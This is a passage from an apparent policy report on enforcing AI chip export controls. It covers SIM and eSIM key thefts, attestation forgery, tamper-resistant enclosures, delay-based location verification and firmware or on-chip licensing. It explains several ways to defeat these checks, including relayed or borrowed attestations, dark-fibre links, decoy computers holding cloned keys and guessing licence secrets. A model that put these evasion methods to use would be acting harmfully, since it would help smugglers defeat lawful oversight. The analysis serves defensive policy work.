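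Gemalto added that stolen keys would expose only 2G calls. That is hard to accept, because 3G and 4G phones also derive their session keys from the SIM's secrets and a challenge that the network sends unencrypted. A thief with those secrets could derive the same session keys.

The theft from SK Telecom is much better documented. The company discovered the breach in April 2025, and a South Korean government investigation found malware on 28 of its servers, some of it dating from 2021. The attackers had taken 9.82 gigabytes of SIM data covering about 26.96 million subscriber identities. The data included authentication keys, which SK Telecom had stored unencrypted.

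SK Telecom offered free replacement SIMs to all of the roughly 25 million people on its network, including customers of smaller carriers that used the network. It had about one million cards in stock in late April and expected another five million by the end of May. In the meantime, it relied partly on a service that blocks a SIM from working in a different phone. South Korea's privacy regulator later fined the company 134.8 billion won (about $97 million).

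Encrypting the database would have helped, but the operator's computers still need the keys to prepare challenges and answers. An intruder who controls those computers may be able to use the keys even if the stored copies are encrypted. An operator can move the calculations into specialised hardware that never releases a key, but this costs more, and an intruder could still use the hardware to get answers during the break-in.

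A thief cannot answer challenges with the GPUs' public keys, so an inspectorate that stores only those keys would not need a mass replacement like SK Telecom's after a breach. It could even publish the keys.

It must still stop anyone from changing the list, since an intruder who replaced a GPU's public key with their own could then answer as that GPU. Nvidia guards against this by signing every device's certificate, but a thief who had the signing key could create certificates for GPUs that never existed.

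#### Generating the key on the chip

A public list gives no protection if the factory kept the private keys. According to Nertney, Nvidia keeps the public key of each H100 and destroys all copies of the private key during manufacturing. This wording suggests that copies exist at some point, and outsiders cannot confirm that all of them were destroyed. The Ritual employee suspects that Intel and AMD keep the equivalent secrets for their processors and could be required to hand them over to the US government, but calls this speculative.

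Generating the key on the chip would avoid this doubt, but every chip would need a sound key generator, and a flaw like Infineon's could go unnoticed. Generating the key there also would not stop the owner from extracting it later.

### One key that many servers trusted

A public-key system can fail widely if each verifier requires only proof that the hardware is genuine. This happened with eSIMs, which download their subscriber data, called a profile, instead of arriving with it. Before sending a profile, the operator's server checks the eSIM chip's certificate and encrypts the profile so that only that chip can read it. The profile includes the secret key that the subscriber will share with the operator.

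In July 2025, Security Explorations, a Polish research firm, announced that it had broken into an eSIM chip from Kigen, which says its technology is in more than two billion SIMs. The researchers extracted the private key for the chip's certificate. With it, they could use an ordinary computer to pose as a genuine chip and download profiles from several large operators in readable form. In a test with Orange Poland, a cloned profile received calls and messages meant for the original.

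The attack exploited a test profile with publicly known keys and, in its original version, required physical access to the chip. Kigen issued a patch and paid the researchers $30,000. The GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, restricted the test profile in a new version of its specification.

The stolen key did not reveal the keys of other chips, but it was valuable because operators' servers would send subscriber secrets to any chip with an accepted certificate. The blockchain networks that Chuang and colleagues studied had a similar weakness. One of them, Secret, shared a single master key among all its machines, and the researchers obtained the master key after extracting the private key that one machine used on the network.

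A compute regulator can limit this damage by tying each permission to a specific GPU. A licence for GPU number 7 should require that GPU's key, and no chip should hold a secret that works for the whole fleet. Per-device records cost more to maintain than a general test for genuine Nvidia hardware, but they prevent one extracted key from compromising the whole fleet.

### Revoking a stolen key

The standard response to a stolen key is to revoke the GPU's certificate, and Nvidia's verifier checks whether the company has done so. But somebody has to discover the theft first. A cloned key produces the same signatures as the original, so the clearest clue would be the same GPU appearing to answer from two places at once. A smuggler can avoid leaving that clue by never letting the diverted GPU attest.

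Revocation is also harsher for a GPU's owner than for a phone subscriber. SK Telecom could give a customer a new SIM with a new key, but a GPU whose key leaks cannot receive a new one because, according to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's identity key is permanent. If Nvidia revoked the GPU's certificate, an innocent owner would have a working GPU, worth tens of thousands of dollars, that could no longer prove its identity. A regulator could offer such owners manual inspections, but inspectors would again have to rely on checking labels and boxes.

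If an extraction method worked on a whole generation of GPUs, revoking the keys known to be stolen would accomplish little, because owners could extract more. Revoking every key in the generation would also disqualify honest owners. TEE.fail has created this problem for users of Intel's servers. The affected machines have the latest updates, and their certificates cannot show which owners have fitted an interposer.

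The verifier also needs current revocation data, and Nertney warns that a verifier cut off from the internet may not have it. A government that runs its own offline verifier for secrecy would have to import new revocation lists regularly, and a stolen key would keep working until the next list arrived.

### Trusting machines in known premises

Since Intel cannot repair its existing processors, Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only specific processors known to be in physically secure places. Several blockchain projects are introducing such allow-lists. Intel likewise says that a platform's owner can identify which machines it controls, so that users can judge how well the owner protects those machines.

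Intel has specified a standard way for operators to do this, Platform Ownership Endorsement. The operator signs an identifier belonging to the processor, and a verifier can use the signature to determine who controls the machine. A factory reset changes the identifier, which invalidates old endorsements. According to the Ritual employee's essay, Intel had not yet released the necessary tools, and AMD had announced no equivalent.

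A bank may have good reason to trust an endorsement from a large cloud company. Google's data centres, for example, have armed guards and biometric locks, and installing an interposer in one would require the help or silence of several people. But an endorsement is weaker evidence when the operator signing it is the suspected smuggler.

Proof of Cloud, a joint effort by several blockchain projects, uses human witnesses to verify that a provider controls particular hardware. More automated levels exist on paper, but the essay reports that none is in use. The witness model suits an export inspectorate better because the witness can be independent of the operator. The labour for a single visit would not be prohibitive. At eight GPUs per server, 100,000 GPUs fill 12,500 servers. An inspector who spent ten minutes on each server would need about 2,100 hours, roughly a working year.

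However, an inspector can only vouch for a machine on the day of the visit. If an attack takes 15 minutes, an owner has plenty of time to carry it out before the next visit. Continuous guards or cameras would cover the time between visits, but only large data centres could easily afford them.

### Sealing the hardware

An alternative is to protect the hardware with a secure enclosure. Petrie and Aarne propose this as part of flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), in which a trusted processor would check how an accelerator is used and the enclosure would protect both from tampering. They discuss three kinds of enclosure.

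| Enclosure | Effect of tampering | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident | Leaves damage that an inspector can find | Somebody has to inspect it, and attackers could apparently defeat some Cold War seals |
| Built around a PUF | Changes the measurements that produce the key, so the key is lost | Producing the key may take seconds, and probes could catch it in use |
| Tamper-responding | Makes sensors erase the keys or disable the chip | It needs a battery, and a false alarm can destroy working hardware |

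A tamper-evident enclosure may be enough for export control if inspectors visit often. An owner could still extract a key, but inspectors could see that the enclosure had been tampered with, and the authority could then revoke that key. This is also the simplest type of enclosure to build, as it probably needs neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism.

Tamper-responding enclosures act without waiting for an inspection. A fine electrical mesh in the wall can detect a cut or a drilled hole, and other sensors detect lasers, radiation and sudden changes in voltage or temperature. The enclosure can then erase the key, which prevents cloning but leaves the accelerator able to compute. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider permanently disabling the chip, for example by discharging capacitors into it. Even a low rate of false alarms would then be expensive. If one enclosure in 10,000 misfired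 each year, owners of 100,000 individually sealed accelerators would lose ten of them.

A barrier designed to keep tools out also makes the chip harder to cool. Nvidia's B200 can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which must pass through the barrier. A barrier between the chip and its cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger enclosure could contain the cooler too, but it would need openings for air or liquid.

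Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they can follow the standard dimensions of a server tray or rack. They are harder to maintain, since technicians should not open them once they are closed. If each accelerator had a 5% chance of needing repair in a given year, an enclosure of eight would have a 34% chance of containing at least one that needed repair, and a rack of 72 would have a 98% chance. Manufacturers could include spare accelerators, which owners would have to pay for.

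Comparable enclosures already protect small cryptographic processors. Petrie and Aarne found four devices from IBM and a company called Private Machines that have the highest US government rating for physical security. No one has publicly broken any of them, although researchers broke an older IBM device. None of the four has to remove nearly as much heat as an AI accelerator produces.

Sealed hardware would also take years to become the norm. Petrie and Aarne estimated that features built into the accelerator would need 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer began work to displace unprotected hardware in frontier AI development. An enclosure added to finished accelerators could arrive sooner. But an owner might have copied the key before the enclosure went on, so a regulator would want a secure chain of custody from the factory or a new key generated inside the enclosure.

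Petrie and Aarne believe that governments can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they could not estimate the cost per device. The cost matters because each device key covers only one GPU. If defeating each enclosure without a trace cost $10,000, hiding 10,000 diverted GPUs would cost $100 million. At $100 each, it would cost $1 million, which a smuggling ring could easily afford.

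## Does a valid answer show where the chip is?

An enclosure that keeps the device key inside a GPU does not stop the owner from passing messages to the chip. In a relay, a machine without the key forwards the verifier's challenge to the genuine chip somewhere else and returns the chip's answer as its own. The owner can do this without a laboratory and without breaking any cryptography. The key never leaves the chip, and the verifier receives a valid signature on a new nonce but is wrong about which machine it is dealing with.

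### A borrowed GPU attestation

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues showed that a genuine Nvidia attestation from one computer can be accepted as coming from another. They tested dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running programs in protected virtual machines (software-defined computers whose memory the processor encrypts). They forged the Intel processor's attestation with a key they had extracted, and they borrowed the GPU's attestation from a different computer. Both attestations passed, while the two programs (a notebook tool and a chatbot interface) ran without any protection.

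Goodin (2025) points out in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that Nvidia's attestation report is not bound to the virtual machine that the GPU serves. The signature covers the nonce and the GPU's measurements, but nothing in the report identifies the computer using the GPU. A customer who receives valid reports from a processor and a GPU therefore cannot tell whether the two are in the same server.

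Nvidia does not appear to have published a fix. Adding the computer's name to the report would not be enough, because a GPU can only get that name from its host, which the owner controls. A processor whose key is still secret could attest to the GPU attached to it, but in this attack the processor's key had already been stolen.

A dishonest owner could deceive an export inspector more easily. If the inspector only wants to know whether GPU number 7 is in Kuala Lumpur, a server there can forward the nonce to the real GPU in Shanghai and return its signed report, without needing an Intel key. However, Shanghai is about 3,750 km away, so the detour adds a delay that the inspector can measure.

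### How distance bounding works

Distance bounding uses an answer's travel time to limit how far away the prover can be. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, records when it sends a nonce and when the signed answer arrives. The messages cover the distance twice, so

distance ≤ v × (round-trip time − processing time) / 2

Here v is the fastest speed the messages could travel, and the processing time is the shortest time the chip could take to compute its answer.

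Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If an answer arrives 12 ms after the landmark sends the challenge, and nothing is subtracted for processing, the chip is at most 200 × 12 / 2 = 1,200 km away. At the vacuum speed of light, 300 km per millisecond, the limit is 1,800 km. If the chip needs at least 2 ms to sign, the fibre limit falls to 1,000 km.

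If the landmark subtracts too much time for signing, it will underestimate how far away the GPU could be. For example, if it subtracts 2 ms but the owner gets the GPU to sign in 1 ms, the GPU could be 1,100 km away when the landmark calculates a maximum of 1,000 km. A cautious verifier would subtract nothing unless it had good evidence of the minimum signing time.

An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make it look nearer, because no signal travels faster than light. A fast answer therefore proves that the key is close, while a slow one could mean a distant chip, a congested network, an indirect route or a deliberate delay. The landmark near Kuala Lumpur can confirm that a GPU is in the area, but no delay measured there can prove that the GPU is in Shanghai.

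This protection depends on an unpredictable nonce, since otherwise a computer beside the landmark could immediately return signatures that it had collected in advance.

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that stalling also looks suspicious, because delayed answers widen the range of possible locations, perhaps to the whole globe. In fibre, a round trip of 200 ms allows a distance of up to 20,000 km, about as far apart as two places on Earth can be.

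### The proposal for AI chips

CNAS discussed location checks for AI chips in *Secure, Governable Chips* in January 2024. Later that year, Brass and Aarne (2024) worked out a delay-based version in more detail in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They rejected satellite positioning because the signals often do not reach inside data centres and researchers had faked them with about $200 of equipment. They also rejected IP address lookup because an owner can route a chip's traffic through another country.

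They illustrated the method with real network delays to a landmark in Osaka. The fibre distances below are theirs, and the last column uses the same formula with the speed of light.

| Chip's location | One-way delay | Maximum distance in fibre | Maximum distance at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |

With the fibre limit, the Tokyo chip cannot be in China. The Shanghai chip could be in China or in many other places, so a regulator would have to investigate.

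The assumed signal speed matters because a determined owner might use radio or laser links, which carry signals faster than fibre. At the speed of light, an honest chip in Tokyo could be up to 1,400 km from the Osaka landmark, judging by its response time. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the landmark could no longer rule out that the chip is in Shanghai. A landmark in Tokyo would solve this problem but require another server.

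After some experimentation with real delays, Brass and Aarne thought the speed-of-light rule might fail to confirm the location of honest chips in more than half of cases. This was an informal guess, not a measured error rate.

A follow-up document, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips* and informed by interviews with seven academics, describes how a system could work in practice:

1. The verifier rents landmark servers from cloud companies, with more of them near the borders of restricted countries.
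2. The landmarks exchange messages with one another. Since they know their own locations, they can learn how delay relates to distance in each region.
3. The chip's owner configures the firewall to let the landmarks' messages through.
4. The chip proves its identity with a certificate issued at the factory.
5. Several landmarks each time a series of exchanges, typically 20, and keep the shortest time.
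6. Each landmark converts its time into a maximum distance, and the system finds the region where the resulting circles overlap.
7. The system repeats the process over hours or days and flags a chip only if the suspicious results persist.

Keeping the shortest time is sensible because congestion can only slow an answer down. If one exchange in ten avoided congestion, the chance that at least one of 20 exchanges did would be 88%. The extra attempts do not help a cheat under a strict physical limit, because no answer can travel faster than light.

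Most GPUs cannot run a network connection themselves, so the server's main processor has to relay their messages. If the processor could answer the timed messages by itself, the landmarks would measure the distance to the processor, and the GPU could be anywhere. Each timed answer therefore needs the GPU's own signature on a new nonce. The measured time then includes the time the GPU takes to sign, and each millisecond of uncertainty about the signing time adds 100 km of uncertainty about the GPU's distance if the signal travels through fibre.

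#### When a chip can look nearer

The second step has a weakness. Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, so a limit based on the speed of light in fibre is often too generous to be useful. The follow-up document proposes a tighter limit based on the landmarks' measurements, using a curve that about 95% of them satisfy, so about one measurement in 20 would break the limit even if nobody was cheating. An owner with a faster connection than ordinary internet users could also break it deliberately.

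Such connections can be rented as dark fibre, which is cable that a customer leases for its own traffic to avoid the congestion and detours of the public internet. Kaliningrad, a Russian territory, is about 100 km from the Polish city of Gdańsk. If ordinary traffic in the region covered 60 km for each millisecond of round-trip time, the curve would place a GPU that answered a server in Gdańsk in 1 ms at most 60 km away. Over a direct private fibre, a GPU in Kaliningrad could answer just as quickly from 100 km away, across the border. Brass and Aarne estimated that leasing such a line would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which somebody hiding a large cluster could afford.

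Even over dark fibre, signals cannot travel faster than the physical limit of 200 km per millisecond. The verifier must therefore choose between this limit, which almost nobody can cheat but many honest owners' chips fail, and a tighter one that works only against owners with ordinary connections.

### How accurate are the measurements?

According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, Kohls and Diaz (2022) located machines in Europe to within 100 km using 80 landmarks, and Sheng and colleagues (2024) achieved similar precision in the United States with 450. Neither test used AI chips. An error of 100 km is small enough to distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Shanghai, but not Gdańsk from Kaliningrad. Seoul is harder still because it is only about 40 km from North Korea. A landmark in Seoul could rule out a location across the border only if the answer arrived within about 0.4 ms.

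Both tests were also in regions with good internet connections. Brass and Aarne found an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is roughly nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is. Neither figure would be useful for locating a chip from a landmark in Seoul.

A location method that is accurate when nobody interferes may still be inaccurate when an owner manipulates the delays. Brass and Aarne cite a 2010 study by Gill and colleagues in which added delays moved a machine's apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of avoiding detection. Systems that estimate a single most likely location are vulnerable because they treat a longer delay as evidence of greater distance. If a system calculates only maximum distances, added delay enlarges the circles those distances define,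 but the machine's true location always remains inside them.

The landmarks also need protection. Brass and Aarne report that an attacker who controlled a third of them could shift the estimated location by about 700 km. Landmarks inside China would improve precision there, but the Chinese government could seize or tamper with them.

Nobody appears to have published a false-alarm rate for AI chips. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that Nvidia demonstrated its location feature privately before releasing it. The demonstration shows that the company had a working version, but it provides no error figures. Fleet Intelligence, the service that now includes the feature, doesn't provide them either.

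If 1% of daily checks failed on 100,000 GPUs that were where their operators said they were, there would be 1,000 false alarms a day. If failures were random, requiring three in a row before raising an alarm would reduce this to about one every ten days. But failures caused by an indirect network route are not random, and all the GPUs in a data centre with a poor connection could fail together every day. A regulator would therefore need to test the system at each large data centre while the GPUs were known to be there, and then investigate any later changes in the results.

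### A decoy with a cloned key

Distance bounding measures the distance to the nearest copy of the key. If the only copy is in the GPU, this is the distance to the GPU. But an owner who has extracted the key can put a copy on a small computer at the approved site, and that computer can answer for a GPU that is training models in Shanghai. The answers are valid, and they arrive quickly because the computer is at the approved site. Adding more landmarks would locate the computer more precisely but would not reveal where the GPU is.

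Tee and Happel proposed fingerprints because of this weakness. An owner would have to extract a separate key for each GPU they wanted to hide, but one decoy computer could hold thousands of clones.

An inspector who visited the site would find a small computer instead of racks of GPUs. Occasional visits are therefore still useful even if every electronic check succeeds, and the threat of a visit might force smugglers to provide convincing replicas as well.

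### Slow answers hide distance

Distance bounding requires answers that take a short and predictable time to compute. Tee and Happel's fingerprint takes about 2.9 seconds. If an owner could compute it 1% faster, perhaps by running the GPU at a higher clock speed, the answer would be ready 29 ms early. The owner could use that time to send messages to and from a GPU as far away as

200 × 29 / 2 = 2,900 km

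without making the total any longer. That is more than twice the distance from Osaka to Shanghai. To keep this error below 100 km, the verifier would have to know the fastest possible run time to within 1 ms, or about 0.03% of the total.

The verifier could time a quick signature instead and use the fingerprint only to identify the GPU. But an owner with a cloned key could have a decoy at the approved site sign the nonce while the real GPU computed the fingerprint abroad. Both checks would pass because nothing ties the two answers to one machine. Chuang and colleagues exploited the same weakness when they combined attestations from different computers.

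### When a chip does not answer

El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), drawing on an article in IEEE Spectrum, compares location checks for GPUs to Apple's Find My, which locates lost phones. The comparison explains the purpose of the checks but is misleading about the owner's motives. Unlike someone who has lost a phone, a smuggler doesn't want the device to respond, and can disconnect the GPU from the landmarks while still using it for training on a private network.

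A GPU may fail to answer because smugglers have diverted it, but also because it is in storage or under repair, or because a new firewall blocks the landmarks' messages. Suppose that 2% of 100,000 registered GPUs are silent for innocent reasons and another 500 are silent because they have been diverted. Only one in five of the 2,500 silent GPUs would then be a diverted one.

A missing response is poor evidence for a prosecution but a good reason to investigate, especially if the GPUs that fail to respond have something in common. El Español describes the arrest on 1 October 2026 of a man accused of sending more than $300 million worth of GPU servers to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. If all the servers sold to one buyer had failed to connect after delivery, a regulator would have had an obvious place to start.

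*Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes that owners report resales and decommissioning, so that fewer GPUs stop responding without explanation. An owner could still falsely report that a diverted GPU was in storage, but an inspector could visit the warehouse to check. The regulator could also set a deadline for the owner to reconnect an unresponsive GPU or show it to an inspector.

A more forceful approach is to make the GPU slow down or stop working if it has not recently passed a location check. A smuggler who disconnected it would then lose some or all use of it. Brass and Aarne note that the GPU would need a reliable clock to measure the time since its last successful check. Nvidia would also find this approach harder to accept. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that measuring delays requires no kill switch, a feature that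 Nvidia has publicly argued against putting in GPUs. A GPU that shut itself down after missed checks would have something very close to one. False alarms would also do much more harm, since a network fault could stop an honest customer's work.

### Cheaper than inspections

Brass and Aarne estimated that a basic system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They expected several dozen landmarks to be enough, at $1,500 to $3,000 each to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to operate. At those prices, 40 landmarks would cost between $300,000 and $900,000 over three years. A network of 450, the number used in Sheng and colleagues' American test, would cost between $3.4 million and $10.1 million over the same period. These sums cover servers and data-centre fees, but not the staff who would investigate suspicious results.

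*Tracking AI Chips* (Center for Security and Emerging Technology, September 2026) compared the available methods on how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they were. It concluded that delay-based checks and physical inspections were the most feasible. It judged delay-based checks more cost-effective and easier to scale than inspections, since another GPU adds little to the cost of a landmark but gives an inspector more work.

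CSET was less optimistic about the total benefit. It expected the checks to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warned of "significant shortcomings" that it thought had received too little attention. It recommended following up the leads with inspections, so the savings depend heavily on the false-alarm rate. A system that produced a thousand false leads a day would need more inspectors than the agency has.

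CSET also recommended that a certified third party run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia runs the servers for its location feature, and it loses sales if its customers turn out to be smugglers.

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that a check can be worth having even if smugglers can evade it, as long as evasion costs them enough. This standard is reasonable for export enforcement. If smugglers had to extract each GPU's key and maintain a decoy to hide it, small rings might give up, but a government could continue.

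### A correct location with an unknown user

A correct location, like an inventory, does not show who is using a GPU. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be providing cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The landmarks would measure the same delay in both cases. *Location Verification for AI Chips* accepts this limit and treats rented chips in permitted countries as outside its system's scope.

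Renting is already a common workaround. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, some Chinese companies rent computing power from foreign data centres instead of buying Nvidia's chips. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit authority to regulate such rentals. To enforce it, officials would need evidence about customers, such as contracts, payments and account records.

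Location checks also reveal little about the work a GPU is doing. Brass and Aarne suggested that regulators might detect training runs by looking for large groups of active chips, but they considered this impractical if the location is uncertain by more than several kilometres. With an error of 100 km, a thousand GPUs around Kuala Lumpur could be one training cluster or the separate servers of fifty companies. Attestation would not distinguish these cases either, because the GPU's signed measurements describe its firmware, not the model a customer is training.

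Finally, landmarks can check only the GPUs that somebody has registered. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (CSET and Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia's sales records could show which of its GPUs are missing from the register, but they don't cover chips that Chinese companies design and manufacture themselves.

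## How can a chip recognise the authority, and the authority recognise the operator?

A smuggler who never lets a diverted GPU contact the landmarks can still train models on it. Offline licensing would make this much harder, because the chip would stop working unless it regularly received permission from an authority.

The authority proves its identity to the chip by signing with its licence-signing key, and the chip needs only the authority's public key to check the signature. A 3G phone checks its home network in a similar way, but with a secret key that both sides hold. The scheme is "offline" because the chip needs no connection of its own. The owner can carry messages between the chip and the authority, on a memory stick if necessary, but cannot alter a licence without invalidating its signature.

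### A licence check in firmware

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) designed a firmware version of the numbered, device-specific licences that O'Gara and colleagues describe. It would run on existing chips. Each licence allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week.

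1. The owner sends the regulator a list of its chips' device IDs.
2. If the regulator approves, it signs licences for those chips. The manufacturer can deliver them.
3. When a chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware, then looks in its memory for an unused licence.
4. The chip checks the licence's signature with the regulator's public key, which is in the firmware. It also checks that the device ID is its own and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
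5. The chip permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
6. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

A licence therefore expires after a certain amount of use, not on a certain date. Switching the chip off also cancels any remaining allowance, because saving it would require rewritable memory that the owner could not tamper with.

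The licence number prevents reuse only if the chip records it where the owner can't erase it. Petrie suggests using spare fuses, which a chip can burn but not restore. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. If each licence used one fuse, 100 fuses would support weekly licences for less than two years, and every restart would use another fuse. Longer licences would save fuses, but a diverted chip would run for longer after the regulator stopped renewing its licence.

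For chips without suitable memory, Petrie proposes that the chip generate a request containing random data (a nonce) each time it starts, and that the regulator sign the request. This also prevents stockpiling, because the regulator can't sign a request until the chip generates it. An owner could save up numbered licences and keep using them after the regulator had cut it off, unless the regulator, before issuing more, demanded an attestation that the owner had used the earlier ones. However, a chip that needs a signed nonce can't be restarted while the regulator is out of reach, even by an honest owner.

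The main advantage of firmware is speed. Petrie roughly estimated three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version, and public documents imply that Nvidia's H100 already has the necessary security features. Getting owners to install the update could be harder. Petrie suggests making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases, but neither would matter much to someone with smuggled chips. The update must also make the chip refuse older firmware, or an owner could return to a version without the licence check.

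### Thousands of checks on one chip

If a chip relies on a single firmware check, an attacker who disables that check unlocks the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into future accelerators. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, and checks licences independently.

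When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero and generates a 128-bit nonce. The owner sends the nonces to the authority, which returns a signed licence for each one. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring and increases its allowance. Each operation uses one unit of the allowance, and the block stops when it reaches zero. Petrie calls this a dead man's switch. The authority could not rely on sending an "off" signal, because the chip might be in a shielded room with no internet connection.

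A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. The blocks contain no secret that an owner could extract, which leaves physical tampering as the obvious attack. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. If each chip had 1,000 blocks and the project had to alter every one, it could spend at most $100 on each of the 10 million alterations. The circuits on the newest chips are also finer than most editing tools can resolve.

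#### Can an owner reuse a licence?

An owner could reuse a licence if a block generated a nonce that the authority had already signed. Petrie estimates the risk for a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, receiving two licences a day for five years. The number of licences is

10^3 × 10^6 × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10^12

Petrie's footnote multiplies the same factors to 36 × 10^12, which is about ten times too high. With the corrected total, the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is

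3.65 × 10^12 / 2^128 ≈ 10^−26

instead of the paper's 10^−25. The correction makes no practical difference. Even the chance that any two of the trillions of nonces match is only about 2 × 10^−14, by the birthday calculation.

A poor random number generator would be much more dangerous. Suppose a fault or a tampering owner left the nonces with only 32 bits of entropy. An owner of 10,000 chips would receive 20 million licences a day, and after seven months would hold licences for more than 60% of the possible nonces. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness in each block. Some blocks could instead use a unique ID and a counter, which would take about 2,000 fuses for five years of daily licences.

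On the same figures, the authority would have to produce 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second, so its licence-signing key would be in constant use and could not be locked away between weekly signings. Under the firmware design, weekly licences for a million chips would require fewer than two signatures a second, which the authority could produce in batches on a computer with no network connection. The block design gives the authority tighter control over the chips but exposes its key to more risk.

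### Losing the licence-signing key

A chip's blocks offer no protection against someone who steals the key they all trust, no matter how many blocks the chip has. The table compares the theft of that key with the loss of a device key, for a fleet of a million chips.

| | One device key | Licence-signing key |
|---|---|---|
| What a thief can do | Answer as one chip | License all million chips |
| Remedy for theft | Revoke one certificate | Replace the public key in every chip |
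| Effect if every copy is destroyed | One chip cannot prove its identity | No chip can obtain a new licence |

The last row matters because a million accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $30 billion. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places to prevent such a loss, though each backup gives thieves another target.

A stolen key is easiest to replace in the firmware design, where the manufacturer can send out an update with a new public key. But an owner with forged licences has no reason to install the update. The firmware design also depends on the key that the manufacturer uses to sign firmware. A thief with that key could make chips accept firmware with no licence check, and a bribed employee could do the same by putting a backdoor in an official release.

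In the block design, nobody can change the chip's public key after manufacture. Designers could include a spare in case the authority's private key is stolen, but a chip that accepts either key would still accept signatures made with the stolen one. The authority would need a way to disable the old key permanently, and the owner, who carries all the messages, could withhold that instruction. A spare would therefore let honest owners keep using their chips after a theft, but it would not stop dishonest owners from using the stolen key.

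Petrie suggests giving each batch of chips its own key to limit the damage if a key is stolen. With ten batches, one stolen key would unlock a tenth of the fleet, as long as the authority did not keep all ten keys in the same place. This is awkward if the key is built into the wiring, because the manufacturer would have to change part of the chip's layout for every batch.

The signature algorithm is just as permanent, and the blocks use ECDSA, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. Petrie therefore recommends a mixture of blocks, some with quantum-resistant algorithms and some with no cryptography. A forger would have to defeat every kind, but the authority would have to protect a secret for each, and losing any one secret would stop the chip.

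The blocks with no cryptography rely on a shared secret of 10,000 bits. The nonce selects 50 of those bits, and a valid licence must contain them. About 100 licences over five years would reveal at most half the secret. An owner would then typically have to guess 25 unknown bits, which Petrie says would take about a year at one guess a second (2^25 is about 34 million). The block would be weaker if the owner could restart it after each wrong guess. Some new nonces would happen to select mostly known bits, and the average number of attempts would fall to

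(4/3)^50 ≈ 1.8 million

With one second to generate each nonce and another to check each guess, that is about six weeks.

### Sharing the power to sign

An authority can reduce the risk of theft by dividing the power to sign. In an m-of-n scheme, any m of n parties can issue a licence together, but fewer than m cannot. The chip can hold n public keys and require m valid signatures, or it can hold one public key while each party holds a share of the private key.

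A small 2-of-3 example shows how shares work. As in the earlier toy example, the private key is 7 and only remainders after division by 23 count. The dealer draws a line that passes through 7 at x = 0, such as

y = 7 + 4x (mod 23)

and gives the three parties its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two parties can work out the line and follow it back to 7. One party alone learns nothing, because a line from its point could reach any value at x = 0. In real schemes the parties can produce a signature without ever putting the key back together, so no single computer holds it.

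If signing a licence takes m of n key shares, each held by a different party, a thief needs m shares to forge licences, while n − m + 1 parties can stop all licensing by refusing to sign or losing their shares. Petrie mentions requiring two-thirds of the approved regulators. With six regulators, four could issue a licence and three could block one. Requiring all six would make forgery harder, but any one of them could then shut down the whole fleet. These thresholds protect against theft only if the regulators are independent. If all six used the same flawed software, one attack might capture every share.

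Petrie leaves open who should hold the shares, but mentions domestic regulators and countries in an international agreement as options. He argues against letting chipmakers decide on licences, because they have conflicts of interest. For chips exported to Malaysia, for example, the US Commerce Department, the Malaysian government and an international body could each hold one share, with two needed to sign a licence. This would prevent the US from shutting down Malaysia's data centres alone, and Malaysia from licensing diverted chips alone. O'Gara and colleagues list multi-party licensing as a subject for further research.

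At 23,000 signatures a second, officials could not review each licence, so the parties would have to program their computers to approve any request that met agreed rules. An intruder who could submit false requests that met those rules would obtain genuine licences without stealing any shares.

### Kill switches and backdoors

Nvidia has objected to this kind of control because it is concerned that an attacker could take over a mechanism meant for a regulator. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", only vulnerabilities that need to be eliminated.

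According to the same article, the Chip Security Act would require location verification but not a kill switch. That is a fair defence of the act, but it doesn't apply to offline licensing, which Petrie calls an off-switch. Some policy experts also feared that location tracking would lead to more intrusive controls.

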